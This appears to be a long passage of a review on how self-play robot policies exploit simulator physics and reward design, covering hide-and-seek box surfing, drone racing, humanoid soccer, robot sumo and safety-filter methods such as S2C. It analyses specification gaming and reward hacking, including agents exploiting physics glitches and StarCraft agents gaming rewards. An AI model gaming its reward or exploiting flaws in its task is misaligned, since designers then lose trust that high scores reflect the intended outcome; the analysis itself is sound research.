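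Simulated bodies sink into each other. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of robot hands and the simulators used to train them, lists three causes. Some simulators control only the speed at which bodies approach, and any remaining speed carries one body into the other during the time step. Designers also choose how soft a contact is, which determines how far a loaded foot sinks. Finally, a simulator that stops its calculation early leaves an error.

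A robot can exploit the overlap when the simulator pushes the bodies apart again. If a rover's wheel gets wedged under a foot and ends up 2.5 millimetres inside it, and the simulator removes the overlap in one 5-millisecond step, the bodies separate at half a metre per second. If all of that motion went into a 20-kilogram rover, the rover would gain 2.5 joules that no motor had supplied, about twice the energy needed to tip an ANYmal with a narrow stance. Simulators usually damp such corrections, but over 10¹⁰ training steps a policy may come across positions where the damping is too weak.

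Simulated friction also has errors. The true limit of friction is the same in every direction along the floor, so a diagram of it is a circle. PhysX, the physics engine in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, replaces the circle with straight-sided shapes, which Abuelsamen says biases friction towards the corners. If the shape were a square drawn around the circle, a foot would have 41 percent too much grip along the diagonals. An ANYmal that should start to slide at 392 newtons could then withstand 555 by bracing along a diagonal. A square drawn inside the circle would instead give up to 29 percent too little grip.

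MuJoCo belongs to a family of methods that keep the circle but let contact act across a small gap. The gap is roughly

time step × μ × sliding speed

With a simulation time step of 5 milliseconds and a friction coefficient of 0.8, the floor could support a foot skidding at 2 metres per second while the foot is 8 millimetres above it. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (2021) notes that researchers have observed unphysical effects in MuJoCo when surfaces slip.

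When objects stay in contact at several points, methods that process the contacts one at a time can also produce false jamming forces, which hold an object in place until it starts to slide. To save time, a simulator may wrap a hollow part in a simple outline without hollows, so that a fingertip meets solid material where the picture shows a gap. A leg could likewise catch on a gap in a rover that the simulator treats as solid.

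Simulated motors may also be too strong, like those in *ArtifactArena*. A motor that exerts 40 newton-metres at any speed delivers 400 watts at 10 radians per second and 4,000 watts at 100, so a policy could learn kicks that would need a much larger motor in reality.

These errors matter much more for gripping than for ordinary walking. In one comparison that Abuelsamen describes, the choice of contact method hardly affected how fast a simulated quadruped moved over flat ground. In another, MuJoCo's developers closed a simulated hand around a capsule in four simulators and found that the longest time step at which it kept its hold differed by a factor of 500. A policy can therefore walk convincingly in a simulator that does not reliably model one robot holding another.

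### Hide-and-seek

The best-known simulator exploits in self-play come from a game of hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained one to three hiders against one to three seekers in MuJoCo. Each player is a simple round body, not a model of a real robot, and moves by applying a force to itself. It can grab a nearby object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it.

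The arena contains three to nine boxes, two ramps, and fixed walls. A match lasts 240 steps, and for the first 96 the seekers cannot move and nobody scores. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them. The seekers receive the opposite. Neither team is rewarded directly for using the boxes or ramps.

After about 25 million matches, the hiders had learned to build shelters out of boxes and lock them. The seekers needed another 75 million matches to learn to climb in with a ramp. Within 10 million more, the hiders were moving the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there before the seekers could move. The researchers thought this would be the last stage.

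By 380 million matches of simulated hide-and-seek, the seekers had learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter, which Baker and colleagues call surfing. A person standing on a box cannot drag it along by pulling on it, because their feet push back on the box just as hard. In the simulation, the force that moved a seeker had no such reaction and acted whether or not the seeker was on the ground, so a seeker gripping the box moved it too. The flaw was in how the designers had defined movement, and a perfect calculation of contact would not have removed it.

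The hiders learned to counter the exploit by locking every box before building the shelter, although teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a single hider did, and teams of three locked 36 percent more. A learning opponent can make an exploit less useful, but the faulty rule stays in the simulator, and a seeker that finds an unlocked box can still use it.

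The hiders also found an exploit in an early version of the game, which had no outer boundary. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising behaviour by AI systems, recounts that hiders grabbed a movable wall and backed away for ever, using it as a screen. The seekers could not counter this. Packt Hub, a trade publication, reports in its summary of the project that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box only in rare cases. The accounts are compatible if few hiders discovered the trick but those that did always won.

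The researchers put walls around the arena and added a penalty for going too far outside. In the published version, a player receives −10 for leaving an 18-metre square, ten times the size of the reward a hider earns per step for staying out of sight. The exploit was possible because the designers had set no boundary, not because the simulated physics was wrong, since a real robot could also carry a screen away across open ground.

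Forcing ramps through walls did depend on flawed physics. According to Dharna and colleagues, hiders pushed a ramp into a corner at the right angle until it went through the wall and the seekers could no longer reach it. The ramp probably sinks further into the wall as a player keeps pushing, and once it is far enough in, the simulator may push it out on the wrong side. Seekers also launched themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, perhaps because the simulator corrected an overlap too forcefully.

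Locking a ramp at the edge of the arena and forcing it through the wall serve the same purpose, so identifying an exploit requires finding out which forces make a tactic work. Baker and colleagues counted the use of inaccurate physics among the unwanted behaviours and left ways to prevent it to future research. Designers could try thicker walls or shorter time steps. They could also end the match when an object leaves the arena, much as *ArtifactArena* makes a robot lose if it breaks the simulation. OpenAI, where most of Baker's team worked, commented that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit an environment or its physics engine.

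### Drone races

Some tactics from self-play do work outside the simulator. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained pairs of drones in Isaac Sim and then raced the policies on real 32-gram quadcopters without further training. The reward was mainly for getting ahead:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while leading | +10 |
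| Passing a gate while behind | +5 |
| Completing a lap while leading | +50 |
| Each step in contact with something | −0.1 |
| A crash that ends the flight | −2 |

A further small penalty discouraged rapid turning. The reward had no terms for speed, overtaking or blocking, and there was no penalty for causing a rival to crash. Taking the lead just before a gate earned an extra 5 points, while ten steps of contact brought a penalty of only 1, so some barging could increase the total reward.

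Both overtaking and blocking emerged. In one real race, the leading drone defended a narrow lead by swinging wide as it entered a gate, which forced its rival to the outside and into the frame. The drones had also learned when not to take risks. A drone went through the final gate at 8.3 metres per second when its opponent was still racing, but at 5.4 when the opponent had already crashed.

The usual reward in drone racing pays for progress instead. At every step, the drone receives the reduction in its distance to the next gate:

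reward = previous distance − current distance

The progress reward takes points from a drone that flies away from a gate to get around an obstacle, though the drone can win them back on the way in. In simulation, single drones trained with this reward completed all or nearly all of their three-lap runs on clear tracks, but none of their 50 runs on either track once obstacles were added. Pasumarti and colleagues also tried the racing reward without a rival, and the progress reward with a rival and a bonus for overtaking. Across all the simulated races, the policies trained to beat a rival with the simpler racing reward won 91 percent of the time on average.

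The competitively trained drones also transferred better to hardware. On a figure-of-eight track, their average real speed differed from their simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for drones trained alone with a reward for progress. Neither kind collided with anything in the simulated runs used for this comparison. Both did in reality, but the competitively trained drones had clearly fewer collisions per lap, and fewer that ended the flight. The researchers suspect that training against rivals helps because it exposes a policy to a wider range of situations, much as random disturbances would, but they have not tested this explanation.

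Each pairing flew only three real races. The competitive policy drew all three against the drone trained with the overtaking bonus, which lost to every other opponent. Twice the competitive drone crashed while clearly in front, and once it crashed at the start as both drones rushed for the same gate. Pasumarti and colleagues blame the rival's erratic flying, which led to situations the competitive policy had not met in training. A policy that transfers badly can thus disrupt a better one even if it was never trained to attack. Because of these draws, the competitive policy's overall win rate on that track was no higher than that of drones trained alone on progress.

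Blocking carried over from simulation to real drones, but it is a fairly easy tactic to transfer because a drone can block its rival by occupying the space it needs, without touching it. The result is much weaker evidence that tactics that depend on one robot gripping or levering another would also carry over.

### Humanoid soccer

Soccer involves more contact. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration with the OP3, a humanoid that is 51 centimetres tall and weighs 3.5 kilograms. The policy trained in MuJoCo against earlier versions of itself and then controlled real robots in one-on-one matches. The robots blocked shots, shielded the ball with their bodies, and placed themselves between an attacker and the goal.

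To prevent fouls, the researchers penalised a robot for moving towards an opponent less than one metre away. The penalty was up to 1 point per step, compared with a reward of 1000 points for a goal. At 40 steps per second and with the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, a robot lost about 33 points for a full second of barging, while a goal at the end of that second was worth 669. Ignoring the smaller rewards, barging would therefore have increased the robot's expected return if it raised the chance of scoring by more than about 5 percentage points. The penalty discouraged pointless collisions but still allowed useful ones. The trained critic gave lower values to positions close to the opponent, which shows that the penalty had an effect.

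Two other habits worked in simulation but caused trouble on the real robot. Leaning forward made the robot faster, but this depended on an inaccurate simulation, and the real robot often lost its balance and fell. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore added a reward for staying upright. Hard footfalls and kicks broke the gears in the real robot's knees, which couldn't happen in the simulation because it didn't model wear or breakage. A penalty for high knee forces largely stopped the damage.

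The simulated motors were idealised too, always producing exactly the force requested. But the real robots' behaviour was so sensitive to battery charge that they could play for only 5 to 10 minutes at a time.

To prepare the policy for such differences, the researchers randomised the simulated physics. They varied the floor's friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.0, shifted the joint angles, delayed the robot's observations by 10 to 50 milliseconds, and attached up to half a kilogram to its torso. They also pushed it at random every few seconds. Policies trained without these variations and pushes fell over every step or two on the real robot and could not score. With them, the differences were moderate:

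| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Getting up and scoring within 10 seconds | 70% | 58% |
| Walking speed | 0.51 m/s | 0.57 m/s |
| Turning speed | 3.19 rad/s | 2.85 rad/s |
| Time to get up | 0.73 s | 0.93 s |

Each scoring rate comes from 50 attempts, so chance could explain the gap between them. The turning speed is more interesting because it shows that a strange movement is not necessarily a simulator exploit. The robot had found a way to turn by pivoting on the corner of one foot, which depends on friction over a very small area of contact. A simulator seems likely to get that friction wrong, yet the real robot turned almost as fast as the simulated one.

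In September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced a similar but more ambitious result. *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports that a policy trained in Isaac Sim, with scoring as its only objective, played against recent versions of itself for 140 simulated years and learned to dribble past defenders, shield the ball and tackle. The company then transferred the policy to a humanoid robot and challenged it to a match.

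This is the company's own account, and it reports no number of trials, no figures for falls or collisions, and no penalty for fouls. Skild AI says tackling emerged in training, but does not say how often the physical robot did it or whether the tackles would count as fair. The announcement is evidence that a soccer policy from self-play can run on a humanoid, but it does not show how well the contact tactics transferred.

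### Whether a tactic survives

These cases suggest testing any unplanned tactic where the errors in the simulated physics are different or absent. Researchers can run the policy in a second simulator, in the first simulator with randomised physics, or on a real robot.

Testing a tactic in a second simulator takes fairly little work, and PhysX and MuJoCo are a useful pair because they approximate friction differently. If a tactic depends on extra grip along the diagonals in one, it should work less well in the other. The comparison would miss flaws that the two models share, such as overly strong motors.

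A policy may also fail in a new simulator for reasons unrelated to the tactic being tested, such as slightly stiffer joints that make the robot stumble, so researchers need to check its ordinary skills too. If a rover still drives and pushes well but can no longer topple quadrupeds, its leg attack may have depended on a flaw in the first simulator. If it can barely drive, researchers can learn little about the attack from the test. They could also train new policies from scratch in the second simulator and see whether the same tactic appears.

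Dharna and colleagues retell an extreme case from an experiment by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which the training simulator was a neural network that imitated the video game Doom. The policy learned to move in ways that stopped the monsters from shooting, and could even put out fireballs as they formed. This was impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy finds situations where the imitation is wrong and then fails in the original.

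Randomising the physics tests a tactic only against the properties the designer varies. Changing the friction would probably ruin a tactic that needs an exact amount of grip, but box surfing could survive because the flawed movement rule would be unchanged. Forcing a ramp through a wall is more likely to depend on the simulator's time step. If a tactic disappears when the researchers halve it, the tactic probably relied on a numerical error.

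A real robot has none of the simulator's errors, so a tactic that works on one is physically possible, at least for that machine on that floor. Failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be a worn joint, a slow sensor or, as in the drone races, an opponent behaving in a way the policy has never seen.

### Leg attacks and dragging

Neither sumo tactic has been through any of these tests. Peterson and colleagues report results from only one simulator in both the first version of their paper and the revision.

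The sumo researchers describe IsaacLab's physics as high-fidelity and say the earlier MuJoCo contests, including hide-and-seek, used simplified physics. *ComFree-Sim* (2026), which introduces a new contact simulator, nearly reverses this comparison. It says that MuJoCo's developers built it for robotics, whereas PhysX, on which Isaac Sim runs, came from games and animation, where plausible-looking motion mattered more than accurate contact. PhysX's origins do not show that the sumo results are wrong, but calling the physics "high-fidelity" does not establish its accuracy without a test.

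The leg attack seems the more likely of the two to carry over to real robots. Under any reasonable model of contact, a quadruped is easier to tip once a rover has knocked one of its feet inwards, and the forces estimated in the previous section are modest. The attack may succeed less often, though, because a rover that gets part of its push from the simulator correcting an overlap would hit less hard in reality. The simulator may also use the wrong friction for the fallen quadruped's body.

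Dragging is less certain to work on real robots, although the estimates suggest that an ANYmal is strong enough. The quadruped has to hold the rover with a leg that has no gripper, while several points stay in contact under load. Simulators are least reliable in this situation. False jamming forces could keep the leg hooked when it should slip off, and a simplified model of the rover's shape could give the leg something to hook onto that the real rover lacks. The leg's motors also have to sustain the pull without weakening or overheating.

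Others could use the released sumo policy to run the easy checks first, such as halving the time step, varying the friction of the ANYmal's body, and replaying the matches in MuJoCo. The first hardware trials could also be simpler than a full fight. A rover could push against one foot of a standing ANYmal fitted with a safety line, to measure how much force it takes to shift the leg. To test dragging, an operator could hook the ANYmal's leg over a switched-off rover, make the ANYmal pull, and see whether the leg holds or slips.

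## Whether these strategies count as specification gaming

Whether the rovers and quadrupeds gamed their specification depends on what the designer was trying to achieve. This is a separate question from whether their tactics would work on hardware, because a tactic can rely on real physics and still be something the designer did not want.

### What the term means

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down instead of stacking it.

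Krakovna and colleagues use "specification" broadly, to include the training environment and any shaping rewards. They also count as specification gaming the case of a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, because the task rested on a wrong assumption about the simulator's physics. They place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. They concede that there is no objective way to tell the good surprises from the bad ones.

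In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) say an agent is reward hacking if it earns a high reward in a way the designer "would not want if they understood". They note that winning is clearly defined in chess, but that in the video game StarCraft people may silently assume limits, such as how many actions a player takes per minute. Robot sumo is more like StarCraft, because leaving the ring is easy to define but a designer may have assumed that nobody would wreck a leg.

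Many researchers, including Dharna and colleagues, treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as the same thing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for what a model learns from a faulty reward in training and "specification gaming" for exploiting a flawed task in deployment. The sumo robots learned their tactics in training and then used them in matches, so the distinction matters little here.

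### The formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical version. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward of a policy π under one reward function, and J₂(π) its average under another. For a given environment and set of policies, the two reward functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

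Suppose J₁ measures the reward the designer wrote down and J₂ the reward the designer had in mind. If switching from policy π to policy π′ raises J₁ but lowers J₂, the score improves but the outcome gets worse. If no two policies in the set are related this way, a higher score never means a worse outcome.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen for an owner who values all three rooms equally. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, it scores 1 for cleaning the attic and 0 for cleaning both other rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, its reward is unhackable with respect to the owner's preferences, because the kitchen, the only unrewarded room, is never worth more to the owner than a rewarded one.

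The sumo reward leaves things out too. As an illustration, suppose the designer values a win at 1 and a loss at −1, as in the match reward, but would also subtract 0.5 for any attack on a leg because of the damage. Every win is still better than every loss, so the two rewards never disagree about which team should have won a match. But they can disagree about policies. With the win rates from the earlier example, 55 percent for pushing and 60 percent for attacking the legs, the averages are:

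| Policy | Written reward | Designer's own values |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Attacking the legs | 0.20 | −0.30 |

Training on the written reward produces the policy that this designer likes less. The same reversal happens if the designer would subtract more than 0.1, the value of five percentage points of win rate.

Hackability is very common because policies are compared by their averages. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the set contains every policy that chooses its movements probabilistically, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains this geometrically. At any policy, each reward has a direction of fastest improvement. If these directions differ, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other.

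Skalse and colleagues also showed that a finite set of policies always allows at least one imperfect but unhackable reward, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that the result needs a small correction for a degenerate case. The result is of little use in robot sumo, where a neural network can adjust its behaviour continuously. We should expect the sumo reward to be hackable, so finding that it is would not be evidence about leg attacks in particular.

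*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this definition as canonical but particularly strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more lenient one, in which a policy is reward hacking only if it gets less true reward than a base policy the designer could have used instead. For a self-driving car, the base policy might be typical human driving.

In sumo, a natural base policy is the robot that has just finished practising with blocks. Suppose it wins only 30 percent of its matches and never attacks a leg. It then averages −0.40 by the designer's values, so the leg attacker's −0.30 is an improvement and doesn't count as reward hacking. But the leg attacker still earns more of the written reward than the better pusher, which is the kind of reversal that Skalse and colleagues describe.

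### What changes in a contest

These definitions treat the environment as fixed, but in a contest a policy's average reward also depends on the opponent. A rover can raise this average by exploiting a weakness in the quadruped, which is the point of a contest. Similarly, a chess player who wins by noticing that an opponent defends badly against knights is not exploiting a loophole in chess.

Comparing two policies against the same opponent can distinguish exploiting the opponent from exploiting the specification. If the rover wins more often by attacking the quadruped's legs than by pushing, it is exploiting something about the quadruped. It is exploiting the specification only if the designer, knowing how both policies win, would prefer the pushing policy even though it wins less often.

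It is harder to judge whether a strategy counts as specification gaming when the training opponent stands in for others. A designer who wants a rover that can beat quadrupeds in general still has to train it against particular ones. In the invented game used earlier to explain best responses, a rover trained only against a quadruped with a narrow stance learns to attack the legs. It then does worse than a pusher against a quadruped with a wide stance, even though the reward is the same.

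The example fits the definition of "model exploitation" in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Two models of how the world responds are exploitable if, with the same reward, one policy is better than another under the first model but worse under the second. The paper is about imperfect simulations, but the definition can also be applied to a frozen opponent, because the opponent is part of the world that a robot faces. The rover has exploited the narrow-footed quadruped as a model of quadrupeds in general, which is a problem only if the designer wanted it to beat other quadrupeds too.

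Something similar can happen outside invented games. The organisers of a robot air hockey competition supplied an opponent, and *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that a policy trained only against that opponent was effective only against it. Those wins were misleading for a team that wanted to win the competition.

### Exploiting the reward or the environment

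Dharna and colleagues divide specification gaming into two overlapping groups. In one, the reward is flawed. For example, StarCraft agents earned points for damaging enemy units, including their shields, so they let the shields regenerate and damaged the shields again instead of destroying the units.

In the other group, the reward may be reasonable but the environment has a gap. StarCraft agents in a different experiment left the area where the training program controlled them. The game's built-in AI then fought the battle for them, and they collected the reward.

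Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between the two groups "necessarily fuzzy", because the reward and the environment define a task together. They sometimes classify a case by how the researchers repaired it. The StarCraft case is in the environment group because the researchers stopped the agents from running away by changing how the map's boundary worked. If the researchers had penalised the agents instead, they say, the case would have gone in the other group. The hide-and-seek players that backed away for ever behind a wall also went in the environment group, because the repair had changed both the arena and the reward.

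This method could place the sumo tactics in either group, depending on the fix. Penalising blows to the legs would change the reward, while training against quadrupeds with a wider stance would change the environment. Nobody has reported a fix for either tactic, so the method cannot yet classify them.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives some support to the idea of a fuzzy boundary. It proves that every exploitable pair of world models can be matched by a hackable pair of rewards in a single environment. However, some hackable pairs of rewards have no matching exploitable pair of world models. Suppose one reward gives points for pressing button A and another gives points for pressing button B, whatever happens next. The two rewards have completely different best policies, but changing how the world responds to the buttons affects neither score.

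An exploit of the environment can therefore always be redescribed as an exploit of some reward, but a designer may not be able to remove it with a sensible penalty. The proof's second reward depends on how often two particular policies visit each situation, which would be an odd basis for a sumo rule.

### Reasons to reject the label

In the Lego task, the height of the block's bottom face was a proxy for stacking, and the arm achieved that height by flipping the block instead of stacking it. In the sumo match that Peterson and colleagues describe, getting opponents out of the arena is the aim itself rather than a proxy for it, so a quadruped that drags a rover over the line has achieved the aim.

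The tactics also resemble those of human sumo, where the recognised winning techniques include trips, pulls and grabbing the opponent's leg. Other simulated versions make toppling the opponent an explicit way to win, including those of Bansal and colleagues and of Al-Shedivat and colleagues, who say they follow the standard sumo rules. In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026), a simulated ant that falls loses the match. Peterson and colleagues have no such rule, so toppling a quadruped is only a step towards winning. It would be strange to call toppling a loophole when it would win the match outright under the more usual rules.

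Peterson and colleagues present the tactics as a division of labour that nobody programmed, not as a fault, and compare them to the strategies that emerged in hide-and-seek. The designers saw what the robots were doing and appear to have been pleased, which counts against calling the tactics specification gaming under the test in *MONA*.

However, Peterson and colleagues may approve of the behaviour because they were building a benchmark for learning algorithms. Krakovna and colleagues note that someone developing such algorithms can welcome a loophole, because finding it shows that the algorithm works, whereas someone who needs blocks stacked cannot. An operator who had to repair the quadrupeds after each match might judge the same behaviour differently.

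### Reasons to accept it

Peterson and colleagues describe sumo as "contact-based elimination", which covers both attacking a leg and dragging a rover. The same paper also lists sumo as its test of "contact-rich pushing", which covers neither tactic, and the robots spent a whole training stage learning to push a block out of the ring. But a preliminary stage is weak evidence of what the designers would insist on, because it shows only which skills they expected to be useful. They also taught the quadrupeds to walk, and did not require them to win by walking.

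In the first version of the paper, the researchers warned about unintended strategies, which shows that they considered some strategies undesirable. But the warning is about reward design in general, so we can't tell from it whether they had leg attacks or dragging in mind.

A better argument starts from the purpose of the training. Peterson and colleagues begin the revised paper by setting a goal of robust policies for competitive uses such as pursuit and security, and they want accurate physics so that the policies will transfer to real machines. If the leg attack beats only quadrupeds that share some peculiarity from training, the rover has learned to win matches without learning the robust skill. The same is true if dragging depends on inaccurate simulated contact forces. Nobody has tested the tactics against unfamiliar opponents or on hardware, so it is not known whether either condition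 holds.

On the present evidence, neither leg attacks nor dragging clearly counts as specification gaming. The robots achieved the stated goal, the mechanics are plausible, and the people who set the task did not object. Leg attacks would count as specification gaming if the designers wanted undamaged robots. Dragging is also questionable because the boundary test is undefined and may let a quadruped pull with a leg planted well outside the ring, which few people would consider staying inside.

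### Six strategies compared

The same questions also apply to other strategies from self-play and to the stalling designs in *ArtifactArena*, where no opponent was learning. All of these results come from simulation.

| Strategy | Was the stated goal met? | Was the intended skill shown? | Does it need a simulator flaw? | Would the designer forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking a quadruped's legs | Yes, once it leaves the ring | Partly, since the rover may still have to push | Probably not, but untested | Not recorded |
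| Dragging a rover out | Yes, if the quadruped stays inside | Only if any forced exit will do | Unknown | Not recorded |
| Sidestepping a charge at the edge | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Stopping a runner by falling | Depends on the version of the rules | No | No sign of one | Depends on the designer |
| Surfing on a box | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stalling for a height tie-break | Yes | No | No | Not recorded |

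The sidestep is the clearest case of exploiting only an opponent. It works because the other robot charges. Bansal and colleagues wanted contests to produce skills of this kind, and human sumo permits the same move, although some spectators consider it poor form.

Designers differ on whether a blocker that wins by falling has done what they wanted. Under the rules of Bansal and colleagues, a blocker that stops the runner but ends up on the ground has only partly succeeded. Gleave and colleagues dropped the requirement to stay standing and were looking for weaknesses in the runner, so they counted the runner's collapse as a success.

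Box surfing is the easiest of these strategies to classify as specification gaming, because it depends on a flaw in the simulation and, according to Dharna and colleagues, the designers hoped for strategies a human player might try. The seekers did find the hiders, as the reward required, so a strategy can meet the stated goal and still count as specification gaming.

### Intentions that nobody recorded

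For leg attacks, dragging and stalling, the answer in the last column depends on what the designers would have wanted, which they did not clearly state. Designers of other contests have been more explicit about passive play. In simulated sumo, Huang and colleagues took 1000 points from both robots for a draw because they thought the robots might otherwise not learn to attack. *Stackelberg Games for Learning Emergent Behaviors During Competitive Autocurricula* (2023) describes a fencing game in which the attacker normally earns one point for placing its sword in a target area, but earns ten if the defender's sword stays there for more than two seconds.

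The developers of a program for the board game Stratego objected to its stalling only after they had seen it. According to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the program often threatened a weaker piece by moving back and forth between two squares. The rules allowed this up to a limit, but human opponents found it annoying, and it led to draws in some games that the program could have won. The developers then restricted repeated threats by their program but not by its opponents.

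This is the closest parallel to stalling in *ArtifactArena*, but it does not settle that case. The organisers' rule against inactivity suggests that they disliked passive play. Yet they also chose to decide ties by height, and it is unclear whether they would object to a robot that carries a heavy weight just to win a tie.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly catalogued specification gaming after a system had found its shortcut. By then, it is hard to separate what the designers originally wanted from their reaction to what they saw. The paper avoids this problem by using a simulated cleaning task in which the gap between the reward and the true objective is known and can be measured exactly. In sumo, designers could likewise write down before training which ways of leaving the ring they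 would accept as a fair win.

Wu and colleagues did something similar in a touchdown game between two four-legged robots trained in simulation. Each robot tries to reach the line at its opponent's end of a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. When the two collide, the robot that was moving faster towards the other is at fault.

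Under these rules, a rover that drove into a standing quadruped's leg would lose immediately, and nobody would have to ask the designers what they intended. But the fault rule may have a gap too. A robot could step into a running opponent's path and stop, so that the opponent is moving faster when they collide and is judged at fault. The rules do not settle whether that would be clever defending or specification gaming.

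## How designers prevent unwanted strategies, and what it costs

Wu and colleagues built their touchdown game to compare ways of keeping robots within rules like these. The simplest method they compared, and the one most designers try first, is to subtract points for unwanted behaviour.

### Penalties and early endings

A penalty has to outweigh what the unwanted behaviour gains. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and a reckless lunge raises a robot's win rate by 10 percentage points but causes a crash in 5 percent of matches. The extra wins add 0.2 points per match, so the penalty for a crash must exceed 4 points to deter the lunge. But a beginner that crashes on half its approaches would then lose more than 2 points per approach on average, which is more than a win is worth. It would learn to stay away from its opponent and never get the practice it needs to approach safely. A much smaller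 penalty would let the beginner keep practising, but it wouldn't deter a skilled robot from lunging.

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes simulated traffic in which some drivers avoid collisions above all else and others largely ignore them. Each driver gets 0.25 points for reaching a waypoint and loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points for hitting another vehicle, where v is its speed in metres per second and C is a random number between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, a driver with C = 0.1 loses less in a crash than it gains from one waypoint, while a driver with C = 0.9 loses more than it gains from seven.

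Designers can also end the episode at a violation, so that the robot loses any points it would have earned afterwards. This backfires if the robot would have lost points by continuing. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes preliminary runs in which the tip of a simulated robot arm had to reach a target among pillars, and a collision ended the attempt. A policy with no extra penalty for coming close to the pillars learned to collide every time, probably because the reward subtracts points at every step for time and for distance from the target, so a crash stops the losses. The researchers instead let the arm pass through the pillars and subtracted 0.2 points for each step it did so.

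Removing a crashed robot works better when the only reward it could still earn is for success. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) describes this for simulated cars that have to reach a goal. A removed car cannot reach its goal, so designers need no separate penalty, and estimates of future reward cannot become too pessimistic.

Another approach gives the policy a budget of violations. PPO-Lagrangian automatically raises the penalty for violations while the policy exceeds its budget and lowers it afterwards. Constrained policy optimization limits each update so that the policy stays roughly within the budget. But the budget limits only the average, so it can permit a rare disaster. Wu and colleagues add that a policy that stays within its budget against its training opponents may exceed it against a new one.

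### A separate safety filter

Wu and colleagues argue that a single policy trained both to win and to stay safe tends to become too cautious or too aggressive, and that an opponent can exploit either fault. Their method, Safety to Competence (S2C), uses separate networks for winning and safety. A safety filter is a controller that changes a policy's action only when the action would lead to a failure, which here means a fall, an exit from the field or a collision.

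The researchers train the filter first, in MuJoCo, without the goal of scoring touchdowns. One network, the fallback policy, learns to keep a Unitree Go2, a small four-legged robot, safe while a simulated adversary learns to make it fail. A third network, the safety critic, learns to estimate whether an action is safe whatever the opponent does.

The second stage trains the policies that play the game. At every step, a policy proposes movements for the robot's 12 leg joints. If the critic accepts the proposal, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the filter searches for the closest action the critic accepts, and uses the fallback policy if it finds none. The policy earns 1 point for a touchdown and loses 1 when its opponent scores, with a shaping reward for walking that fades out during training. It gets no penalty when the filter changes its action, but a policy whose moves the filter keeps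 changing will score less often, so it learns to propose moves the critic accepts.

The same filter stays in place when the robot plays. During training, feints, sudden stops and sudden turns appeared earlier with S2C than with the other methods. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the filter intervening before the robot fails, which leaves more of its practice for the game itself.

### What the theorem guarantees

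An action is safe, in the paper's sense, if it leaves the robot in a position from which it can avoid failure for ever, whatever the opponent does. A perfect filter φ replaces every unsafe action with a safe one and leaves safe actions alone:

φ(s, a) is safe for every action a, and φ(s, a) = a if a is already safe

Wu and colleagues prove that if both players have perfect filters and start from safe positions, a Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game when both players are restricted to safe policies. Suppose one player could do better in the original game by switching to another safe policy. The filter would not alter that policy's actions, so the player would gain just as much by switching in the filtered game, which contradicts the assumption that the filtered game was at equilibrium.

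A perfect filter therefore puts a player at no disadvantage, provided that the opponent also plays safely. The learned filter makes errors, and the researchers leave open how much of the guarantee still holds.

### Results in simulation

The eight rival methods were four ways of training, each tested with and without the S2C filter added afterwards. Wu and colleagues trained every method from five random starts and played them all against each other. In the symmetric game, where both robots try to score, the results were:

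| Training method | Win rate | Games without a violation | Win rate, filter added | Games without a violation, filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Early termination | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

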